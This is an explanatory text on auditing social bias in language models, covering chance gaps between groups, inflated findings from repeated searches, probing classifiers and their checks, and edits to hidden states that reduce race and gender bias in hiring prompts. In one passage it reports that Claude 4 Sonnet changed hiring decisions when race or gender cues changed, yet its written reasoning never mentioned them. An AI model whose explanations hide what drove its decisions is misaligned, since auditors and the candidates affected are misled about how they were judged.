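Alexander and colleagues compared three gender identities, five political ideologies and six racial groups. With 20 personas in each, chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.28 between racial groups. The same gap between gender identities would be somewhat larger than expected by chance. An auditor who ranked the raw gaps would therefore tend to find more bias about race. The auditor would need about 640 personas in each of the six groups to reduce the expected gap to 0.05. The gap expected by chance is smaller when nearly all personas make the same choice.

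Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that many common summaries of group differences have this upward bias. They were studying differences in accuracy, but the arithmetic is the same. For the variance between groups, the size of the error has a simple form:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

The auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. The bootstrap, the usual way to calculate an interval, needs a further correction because it redraws the collected data at random many times and recalculates the result, which adds noise to that already in the data. The interval can then be too high and miss the true value far more often than it should. When Lum and colleagues analysed a well-known dataset on adult incomes, the ordinary method found significant differences between groups and their corrected method did not.

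To account for noise, Alexander and colleagues simulated groups that all had the same rate and counted how often a gap as large as the observed one appeared. This frequency, the p-value, was about 0.0005 for the app scenario. In a scenario about reserving a childcare place, 9 of the 20 white personas chose a large centre, compared with 1 of 20 in each of three other groups. That gap of 0.40 had a p-value of 0.036, so groups with equal rates would produce a gap at least as large about once in 28 tests. Such a result is reasonable evidence if it comes from a single planned test, but much weaker evidence if it comes from a long search.

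### Searching until a difference appears

To search for scenarios for the atlas, Alexander and colleagues took 268 everyday activities from an American time-use survey and paired each with race, gender identity and political ideology, which made 804 pairings. For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario that was not supposed to hint at the group under test. About a third of the personas answered first, and the researchers dropped the scenario if the gap was below 0.12. Otherwise, all 20 personas per group answered, and the researchers kept the scenario if the p-value was below 0.05.

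When a scenario failed, GPT-5.4 could write a new one for the same pairing, up to three times. It received the previous gap and p-value, along with an instruction to aim for a significant difference. The researchers did not adjust the p-values for these extra tries. After they removed scenarios that revealed the group or made little sense, 506 cases remained.

Consider a pairing for which no scenario would reveal a real difference. Each test still has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in four independent tries is

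1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

If all 804 pairings were like this, the search would produce about 149 false findings. An appendix to the study mentions three attempts instead of four, which would lower the chance of a false finding for each pairing to 14 per cent.

This is only a rough guide to the atlas. The early filter removes some scenarios before they can cause a false alarm, but probably not many. With about seven personas per group, the smallest gap above zero is 1/7, or about 0.14, so a threshold of 0.12 removes only exact ties. The tries are also not independent, because GPT-5.4 wrote each new scenario in response to the last result. That feedback could lead it to a scenario with a real difference.

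The atlas contains 506 cases, more than three times as many as chance alone would be expected to produce, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them. But nobody can tell from the p-values which cases are false. The search also tends to exaggerate the real differences, because a scenario is more likely to pass if noise widens its gap.

Alexander and colleagues reply that they set out to discover cases and do not claim to have measured how common such bias is. They also reran the 306 cases they had shown to members of the public on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The new ranking of the groups' choices correlated positively with the original ranking in 92.8 per cent of cases on Gemini and 94.1 per cent on Qwen. Unrelated rankings would correlate positively about half the time, but most of these correlations were strong, with a median of about 0.90. The two groups furthest apart were the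 same as before in only about 53 per cent of cases.

The rerun makes it unlikely that the differences come from a quirk in how GPT-5.4 makes decisions. It is weaker evidence against chance, because all three models used the same personas. GPT-5.4 wrote each persona to address the question behind the scenario, such as how the person chooses between a shared reminder system and a private routine. If it happened to describe more people in one group as private, the other models would read the same descriptions and probably repeat the difference, so new personas would be needed to rule this out.

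An auditor who tries 20 wordings and reports only the worst result has run a similar search, and so has anyone who tries many analogies and quotes only the most shocking one.

### Choosing questions that narrow the estimate

An auditor can also use earlier answers to choose the next question without searching for bias. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) did this to measure a known kind of gap with as few questions as possible. The method applies to models that score texts, such as filters for toxic comments. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which for such a filter is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The gap is the AUC for comments about one group minus the AUC for comments about another.

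The auditor starts with a large pool of texts that already have correct labels, and gets the model's scores for a few of them. A program then trains two small stand-in models. Both must roughly reproduce the scores collected so far, but one is trained to make the gap between groups as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between these two estimates. The program next gets the real model's scores for the texts on which the stand-ins' scores differ most, since those should rule out the most possibilities. It repeats this until the two estimates are close enough.

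Hartmann and colleagues compared this with stratified sampling, which picks texts at random while keeping each group's share constant. They counted how many questions each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a target.

| Model under audit | Target error | New method | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity filter with deliberately added bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
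| Toxicity filter with deliberately added bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving came from a filter that the researchers built to be severely biased, with a gap of about 0.14. For GPT-4.1 mini the gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

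In practice, an auditor does not know the true gap and has to use the interval between the two stand-ins to decide when to stop. For the toxicity filter, that interval contained the true gap at least 95 per cent of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini, it did so only 33 to 37 per cent of the time, probably because the small stand-ins were a poor match for a much larger model. Hartmann and colleagues report that the misses were usually small and advise against treating the interval as a guarantee. An auditor could check it against a separate random sample, though this would offset some of the saving.

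The method also needs labelled texts, a known group for each text and considerable computing power to retrain the stand-ins. It could reduce the cost of rechecking a content filter after every update, but it would not help an auditor who does not yet know which stereotypes to look for in a chatbot's stories.

### Reporting the design

As with analogies, the auditor should choose the test items in advance, along with the groups, wordings, number of answers and main measure, and include all of these in the published report. If the plan changes, the auditor should report when and why. The auditor should also report the result for every wording and task tried, since an average can hide a reversal like the one for GPT-OSS 20B.

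Auditors should report an interval for each estimate and explain which sources of variation it covers. An interval that reflects only repeated replies to the same prompts will be too narrow for a claim about how a model treats a group in general. When auditors report a gap between several groups, they should also give the number of people in each group and the gap expected by chance. Leaving out small groups to make the statistics tidier can further marginalise the people in them, as Lum and colleagues point out. It is better to report a wide interval or collect more data.

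An audit can legitimately search for failures, provided the auditor counts every attempt in the report, including those that found nothing. The auditor should then test each finding on fresh data, with the scenario and the direction of the difference fixed in advance. For the atlas, this would mean writing 20 new personas per group for each case. Of 100 pairings with no real difference, about 19 would pass a search with four independent tries at the 5 per cent level, and only about 1 would also pass a new test at the same level.

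## Probing classifiers: what they can and cannot detect

An auditor can use test prompts to see what a model writes. With access to the weights, the auditor can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's hidden states, much as Gonen and Goldberg did with debiased word vectors. A probe's score is easy to misread, because a high score may come from the probe itself or from the choice of texts, and a low score may mean only that the auditor had too little data.

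### Building a probe

The auditor first collects texts and labels each one. A probe for gender might use sentences about people at work, labeled 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The auditor then runs each text through the model and records the hidden states at one layer. Each token has its own hidden state, which is a list of numbers, so the auditor reduces these to one list per text, usually by averaging them or keeping only the last token's. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, that list has 3,072 numbers.

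The most common probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5, and training has produced weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5. The total is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the text is about a woman. Training the probe changes only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe is linear because a flat boundary, where w · h + b = 0, separates the two predictions.

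The auditor should test the probe on new texts built from different templates. If most sentences about hospitals are about women, a probe can score well by recognising hospitals, and a test with the same templates will not reveal this. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) kept all sentences that shared a context, such as one profession in one sentence frame, together in either the training set or the test set. When they split the sentences at random instead, the AUC rose by at most 0.011. The effect was small because they had paired every context with every group, which is rare in ordinary texts.

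The choice of layer also affects a probe's score. When only some of the texts mentioned a group, Hai and Li got the best score from layer 1 or 2 in five of eight cases, and never from the last layer. Trying every layer and reporting the highest score is another form of repeated searching, so an auditor should choose the layer using one set of texts and report the score on another.

### Style and names in Llama 3.2

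Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, used probes to study how a model processes gendered ways of writing. They had GPT-4 rewrite real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, each in two styles. One style had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and uses of "we", which linguists have found more often in women's writing. The other was more direct, a style linguists associate with men. The researchers then added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name.

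They averaged the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 2,068 of these prompts and trained logistic regressions at each layer. They used five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the data after training on the other four fifths. The probe identified the style with 96.2 per cent accuracy at layer 1 and 98.8 per cent at layer 5. Its accuracy in identifying the gender of the name never rose above 71.7 per cent.

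The first result shows that a probe can use the hidden states to separate prompts where GPT-4 added hedges from prompts where it removed them. It does not show that the model can recognise a woman's writing, because none of the labels came from a real writer's gender. Van Koevering and Field also do not mention keeping versions of the same prompt together when they split the data, so near-copies that differ only in the name may have appeared in both training and testing.

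The second result probably understates what the model represents. The name is in the prompt, so a program with a list of names could identify its gender every time. Van Koevering and Field suggest that the model encodes names only weakly, but averaging across tokens could also explain the low score. A name takes up one or two tokens in a prompt that may have dozens, while the features of a style can appear throughout. A probe on the name's tokens might do much better.

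At layer 0, before the model has processed any context, every probe scored about 50 per cent. This is puzzling because the two styles use different words, and an average of the lists for individual tokens should still reflect that difference. The study gives no explanation, so it would be worth checking how the software recorded that layer.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Suppose an auditor's texts contain only 20 first names, and the same names appear in training and testing. A flexible probe could memorise the label for each name. It would then score well even if the hidden states held only an arbitrary code for each name, with no information about gender.

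Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. With names, "Mary" and "David" might always be A, and "Susan" and "John" always B. Nothing in the model's training corresponds to these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. The check compares the two scores:

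selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If two probes both identify gender with 95 per cent accuracy, but one scores 60 per cent on the control task and the other 93 per cent, their selectivities are 35 and 2 points. The second probe's accuracy is poor evidence about the model, because the probe can learn almost any set of labels.

Hewitt and Liang tested the idea on ELMo, a 2018 language model, with probes that labelled each word as one of 45 parts of speech.

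| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising random labels. This is a good reason to start with a linear probe, although it too learned many of the random labels.

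In a control task, each word must keep the same random label wherever it appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, still recommends control tasks but describes them only as assigning random labels to inputs. If every text got its own random label, even a probe that memorised well could not predict the labels of new texts, so every probe would score at chance on the control task and look selective.

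Others have criticised control tasks themselves. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random task may be too simple to compare with the real one, because it gives a word such as "love" the same label everywhere, while the real task must distinguish the noun from the verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompt-based method scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, which made it look the least selective of the methods compared, but the results of a different check contradicted this.

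An auditor can also design the control to test a particular suspicion. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study unrelated to bias, tested whether its probes had learned only each hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffled the true labels among states from the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. The original probes' AUCs were higher by more than 0.26 on average, so position alone could not explain their success. A bias auditor could similarly shuffle group labels within each template.

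### Measuring the effort a probe needs

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily a probe learns as well as how accurate it becomes. It does this by calculating how few bits are needed to send the labels for a set of texts to someone who already has the hidden states. If the hidden states reveal the labels through a simple pattern, a probe can soon predict most of them, so few bits are needed.

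In the version that is easiest to run, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any help from a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on the labels they share, use them to compress the next block, and retrain after each one. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in the next block)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained after block i gives to the correct labels.

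Suppose there are 100 labelled texts about men and women, in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first 10 labels take one bit each to encode. If the probe then gives each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.8, those 30 labels take 30 × 0.32, or about 9.7 bits. If the retrained probe gives each correct label in the third block a probability of 0.95, the last 60 take about 4.4 bits, for a total of about 24. If the pattern is harder to find and the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.75, the total is about 61 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all 100 texts, but the first needed much less data to reach it.

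Voita and Titov repeated the experiment on parts of speech with a neural-network probe. The first figure in each pair below is for the real labels, and the second is for the random ones.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Length of code (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, so its selectivity was negative. The code for the real labels was still little more than half as long as the code for the random labels, which shows that the real labels followed a more regular pattern. The code lengths also stayed stable across ten probe sizes and designs, while accuracy did not.

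### Accidents in the texts

Neither check would catch the probe that recognises hospitals, because the problem lies in the texts. The pattern it relies on is real and simple, so the probe could have high selectivity and a short code.

To detect such problems, the independent researcher Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe with a classifier that sees only the text, for instance by counting short sequences of words. The text classifier's score is the floor, and the best score that the full input allows is the ceiling. The useful figure is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

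share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the maximum score is 1, a probe that scores 0.96 against a baseline of 0.95 achieves only a fifth of the possible improvement. A probe that scores 0.80 against a baseline of 0.50 achieves 60 per cent of it, so the lower score is better evidence that the model has computed something.

In a 2024 study, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social status from the hidden states of Llama 2 Chat. They reported accuracies between 94 and 98 per cent. Garg reached 92 to 98 per cent with a text classifier that did not use the hidden states. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the user's attributes, so the words alone were enough to predict them. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies do not show whether the model represents the user.

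Testing on a different kind of text gives clearer evidence. In another published study that Garg re-examined, probes trained to tell true comparisons of numbers from false ones were 97 per cent accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a text classifier with the same training did no better than chance. This supports testing on new templates, since a cue in one set of wordings may not exist in another.

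Probes score much lower on real conversations than on ones written for probing experiments. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 chatbot conversations from people who had reported details such as their age, gender and education. They trained linear probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, and never divided one person's conversations between the training and test data, so that the probes could not simply recognise that person's writing. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of a group's members that a probe finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right. The best probes scored about 70 on two equally common groups, where guessing would score about 50.

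A probe's success at predicting gender may partly reflect what people talked about. In one of the two datasets, men were more likely than others to discuss machine learning, and women were more likely to discuss recipes. A probe that recognised these topics would predict gender better than chance, even if the model had inferred nothing about the user.

### Why a probe can miss real differences

A low score is also ambiguous. Hai and Li worked out how the score depends on two quantities, s and α. The separation, s, is the distance between the average hidden states of two groups, measured in standard deviations along the direction that best separates them. α is the share of texts that signal a group at all. "The woman is a doctor" signals the group explicitly, while "The person is a doctor" is supposed to be neutral.

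The AUC depends on how often the probe correctly ranks two texts with different labels. For any such pair, there are three possibilities. Both texts signal their group with probability α², and the best probe then ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Exactly one text signals its group with probability 2α(1 − α). Neutral texts lie midway between the groups, so the distance is only half as large and the probability of a correct ranking is Φ(s/(2√2)). Neither text signals a group with probability (1 − α)², and the probe can only guess. Adding these up gives the highest possible AUC:

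AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

For s = 2, the two values of Φ are 0.921 and 0.760. If 30 per cent of the texts signal a group, the AUC is 0.09 × 0.921 + 0.42 × 0.760 + 0.49/2, or about 0.65. The table compares this AUC with the AUC for groups so far apart that a probe never confuses them when both texts carry a signal.

| Share of texts that signal a group | Best AUC, s = 2 | Best AUC, very large s |
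|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.755 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.595 |

The same model can therefore produce an AUC of 0.92 or 0.55, depending on the texts. Under Hai and Li's assumptions, the limit applies to every classifier, so a more flexible probe cannot exceed it.

An auditor also has to tell a score such as 0.55 from chance. Hai and Li give an approximate threshold for the share of texts that must signal a group:

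α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

Here n is the number of texts in the test, half with each label. The value z₁ sets the false-alarm rate, and z₂ sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. For a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 80 per cent power, z₁ is 1.64 and z₂ is 0.84. With s = 2 and n = 100, the threshold is 2.05 × 2.48 / 20, or about 0.25.

This shortcut is most accurate when the separation is small. Solving Hai and Li's full condition for the same case gives about 0.29, so about 29 of the 100 texts would need to signal their group. That figure assumes the best possible probe, and on artificial data with a known separation, probes that had to learn from examples needed roughly 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical share.

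### Tests on six models

Hai and Li tested the formula on BERT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2, for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence named a group, all 24 combinations of model and group type had an AUC of 1.000, even though the estimated separations ranged from about 8 to 40. When 30 per cent of sentences named a group, the AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, somewhat below the predicted maximum of about 0.755. Across a range of shares of sentences naming a group, the predictions were typically off by 0.015.

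These results support the main point about dilution but provide little evidence about the role of s. With separations above about 6.6, the formula's answer barely depends on the separation, so an auditor could have predicted most of the results from α alone. The tests on artificial data are better evidence for the full formula because Hai and Li could set s to lower values.

The large separations also come partly from the templates. When a language model rewrote the sentences in more natural wording, the separations fell by about half or more, although the AUCs stayed between 0.984 and 1.000. Five of the six models were several years old, and the newest has only 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for current frontier models.

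The formula assumes that each group's hidden states form a bell-shaped cluster with the same spread, and that neutral texts lie midway between the clusters and reveal nothing about the label. Hai and Li ensured that neutral sentences revealed nothing about the label by labelling them at random. They then tested how neutral these sentences were by training a probe only on sentences that named a man or a woman and using it to score unseen sentences such as "The person is a nurse". The probe separated mostly male from mostly female occupations with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.87.

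In real texts, nurses are more often women, so such sentences would help a probe predict gender. Counting only the texts with words like "woman" would miss this signal, and the formula could predict too low a score.

### Unbiased model or underpowered audit

Suppose an auditor tests 100 texts, 10 of which signal a group, and finds an AUC that could easily be due to chance. If the true separation is 2, the formula implies that even the best probe would detect it only about 22 per cent of the time. The result is therefore almost uninformative, and the auditor should report that the audit was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

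To avoid this, the auditor can decide in advance on the smallest separation that would matter, count how many texts signal a group, and calculate the sample size from these. For a separation of 2 and the same error rates, the test needs about 95 texts if 30 per cent of them signal a group, and about 790 if only 10 per cent do. Training the probe requires additional texts.

Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise, repeating five-fold cross-validation five times. When they treated the five results as independent, they got false alarms 22 to 37 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent. The repeats all used the same texts, so they added much less information than five new samples would have. Hai and Li corrected for this by assuming 1.4 times as much random variation, which roughly doubles the number of texts an auditor needs.

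A null result from a large enough audit is more informative, but it still rules out only what the probe could have detected. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) removed all linear traces of patients' demographics from models that read chest X-rays, but nonlinear probes could still recover some of the information. A bias auditor with a convincing null result from a linear probe can therefore say that these texts show no linear separation of the chosen size at that layer. Other texts, layers or kinds of probe might still reveal a separation.

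### Whether decoding gender is evidence of bias

Even a reliable positive result from a probe may have nothing to do with bias. A competent model should continue "Mary lost her keys because" with "she", which requires representing Mary's gender in some form. A probe that separates "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor" may be detecting only the pronouns.

Some researchers nevertheless treat the information itself as bias. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) applied description length probing to BERT and similar models, using nearly 400,000 biographies. They call a layer biased if gender is clearly easier to extract from it than from the same layer of a model with random weights. They argue that a model that encodes gender could use it where it should not, for example when matching CVs to jobs.

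Extractable gender information is a reasonable cause for concern, but counting it as bias makes almost any model that understands pronouns biased by definition. It also leads to conflicting results. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar gave BERT-base further training designed to reduce bias, its scores improved on three benchmarks for stereotypes and gender neutrality. In the last layer, however, gender became slightly easier to extract. The compression of the gender labels, which is higher when gender is easier to extract, rose from 23.47 to 24.63. If the benchmarks and the probe measured the same thing, both should have shown less bias after the training.

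In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue that being able to decode a group from a model does not by itself explain unfair treatment. If a disease is more common in women, a model that represents only the symptoms will still reveal something about a patient's sex. Removing all information about sex would also remove some of the medical information.

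Removing information about group membership from a model can create new unfairness. Suppose 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another have a disease. A model with no information about group membership has to diagnose both groups at the same rate, so its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 20 percentage points. In an experiment on predicting income, removing group information cut the gap in selection rates from 0.40 to 0.04 but widened the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.40. The experiments used tables of personal data and X-rays, so they do not show what would happen in a language model, but the argument about correlated information also applies there.

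An auditor can study bias more directly by choosing a different property for the probe to predict. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), probes predicted whether a model would choose the stereotyped answer, the opposite answer or "unknown". Most were accurate, and the exceptions were in the earliest layers. But a model has to encode its answer before giving it, so the accuracy of probes in later layers is not surprising, and it does not explain why the model chose a stereotype.

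Hai and Li's test on "neutral" sentences is more useful for this purpose. A model doesn't need to place "The person is a nurse" on the female side to handle pronouns correctly, so that placement reveals an association between the occupation and a gender. It doesn't show whether the model is repeating a stereotype or has learned that most nurses are women. The auditor could compare the probe's scores with workforce figures and with people's beliefs, as Chen and colleagues did for stories. The auditor would also need to check whether the association affects what the model writes.

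## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can find gender in a recruitment tool's hidden states whether or not gender affects the tool's recommendations. To find out whether it does, an auditor can change the hidden states while the model is running.

The auditor finds the direction that carries gender, then removes it or pushes the hidden states along it, and checks whether the decisions change. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports an early example. In an LSTM, an older kind of language model, changing the gender information in the input word vectors changed the bias in its later behaviour. The paper also points out that repairing a representation can work only if the model's behaviour depends on that representation.

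### Removing a direction or pushing along it

A common way to find the direction is to average the hidden states for texts about women and subtract the average for matching texts about men. A survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, gives the formula for removing a direction v from a hidden state h:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / |v|²) v

The term after the minus sign is the projection of h onto v, which is the part of h that lies along v. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers and the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A sentence about a woman has the hidden state (2, 1), so h · v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting twice the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6). The same sentence about a man has the hidden state (0.2, −1.4), for which h · v is −1. Subtracting −1 times the direction also leaves (0.8, −0.6), so the later layers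 receive the same input for both sentences.

Setting h · v to zero can produce hidden states unlike any that the model normally computes. A gentler edit sets it to the midpoint of the two groups' values. Here the values are 2 and −1, so the midpoint is 0.5, and both sentences' hidden states become (1.1, −0.2). Steering, which adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction, can turn one group's hidden state into the other's. Subtracting three times the direction from the woman's (2, 1) gives the man's (0.2, −1.4).

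These edits assume that the model encodes gender along a straight line. Bartoszcze and colleagues find good evidence that models encode some concepts this way, but much less evidence that they encode all concepts this way. A model may also encode more concepts in a hidden state than the state has dimensions, in which case editing one concept can disturb others.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed grammatical information from BERT's representations to test which kinds it needs to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

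| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly. Accuracy was this high because the word was visible in the input. BERT clearly used parts of speech, but removing phrase boundaries did no harm, even though probes could find them easily. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.09), though six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

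The result for grammatical roles shows why the random control matters. Removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions ruined its predictions, but removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage, so most of the loss is not evidence that BERT uses information about grammar.

The finding about phrase boundaries is also less clear when the word is hidden, as it was for most of BERT's training predictions. In that test, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing information at random lowered it to 57.3. BERT may therefore use information about phrase endings a little.

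Removing a property can also remove other information correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to BERT and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 73.8 per cent for grammatical roles, so removing grammatical roles had probably destroyed other useful information.

### Erasing a concept with the smallest change

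In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) developed a less destructive method. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average hidden state. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible. For two groups, it rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, and then needs to remove only one direction. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that removing a concept by steering is a special case of the same method.

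When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, the older method removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. Removal had its largest effect at layer 6 with the older method and at layer 11 with LEACE. An auditor who used only the older method could have drawn the wrong conclusion about where BERT uses part-of-speech information.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank one group above another when their averages are equal. The AUC measures this ranking. Suppose nine out of ten texts about women score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while every text about a man scores 0. Both groups average 0, but a random text about a woman outscores a random text about a man 90 per cent of the time, giving an AUC of 0.9. Nonlinear classifiers may recover more information about the group than a linear score does.

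Belrose and colleagues also tested whether erasing gender reduced bias. A classifier used BERT's hidden states to predict people's professions from short biographies. For each profession, they compared how often the classifier was right about women and about men, then combined these gaps into one figure. Erasing gender reduced the combined gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

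When the classifier was retrained on the edited hidden states, however, the gap rose to 0.158. The retrained classifier may have used differences between women and men within a single profession, which can remain after LEACE makes the averages for all women and all men equal. A company that edits a model and then trains a product on it would therefore need to audit the product again.

### Race and gender in hiring prompts

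Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried the approach on hiring decisions. Models decided whether to interview candidates who differed only in signs of race and gender, such as their names. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With short prompts, the four open models had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. Adding details about a real employer, Meta, raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B to 11 points. Wherever gaps appeared in the study, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

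The models' written explanations did not reveal this bias. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signs of race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An auditor could detect the bias by comparing decisions, but not by reading the explanations.

Karvonen and Marks found the race and gender directions using short, invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. They then set the hidden states to the midpoint along both directions, at every token and layer. This reduced the gaps in the open models to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1.

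The edit also worked when the signal was a college instead of a name. The researchers took anonymous CVs and added membership of an alumni network for either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit greatly reduced this preference, even though its directions came from other texts.

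Setting the directions to the midpoint lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In early trials, setting them to zero instead left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks mainly compare the edited models with the originals, not with models that had random directions edited. General damage to the models still seems unlikely to explain the smaller gaps, because acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points in settings without bias. But they edited the race and gender directions together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

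### Whether a direction works on other prompts

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success getting an edit to work on new prompts. They gave Gemma 2B Instruct profiles of invented university applicants, with grades, activities, recommendation letters and a name that suggested the applicant's race.

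To find where the model encoded race, they copied part of one applicant's hidden state into another's. A program adjusted which part to copy to make the model's decision match the one it would have made if only the name had changed. With the best part, the decisions matched 85 per cent of the time. That part had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the hidden state, whereas Karvonen and Marks edited single directions.

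The bias score in the table ranges from 0 to 50 and measures how much decisions about the same qualifications vary with race. The other figures are acceptance rates in per cent.

| Edit | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 | 13.5 |
| Race part replaced with its average | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 | 5.8 |
| Race part removed | 61.3 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 62.3 | 2.6 |
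| Random part removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the admissions test, removing a random part gave a perfect bias score because the model rejected everyone. Removing the race part had the same effect in a similar hiring test. A bias score therefore means little without the acceptance rates. Replacing the race part with its average reduced the bias in both tests, though in admissions it left white applicants with the lowest acceptance rate.

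Nguyen and Tan then applied the race part from the admissions test to hiring decisions. Averaging it reduced the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7, which they count as a successful transfer. But removing a random part reduced the score to 4.0 and left acceptance rates high, so much of the improvement may be unrelated to race.

Averaging the race part of the hidden state failed when the applicant's details appeared as a bulleted list, cutting the overall acceptance rate from about 41 to 4 per cent. The list version also described a less selective university, so the layout may not be the only cause. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, this edit reduced bias no more than averaging the entire hidden state did.

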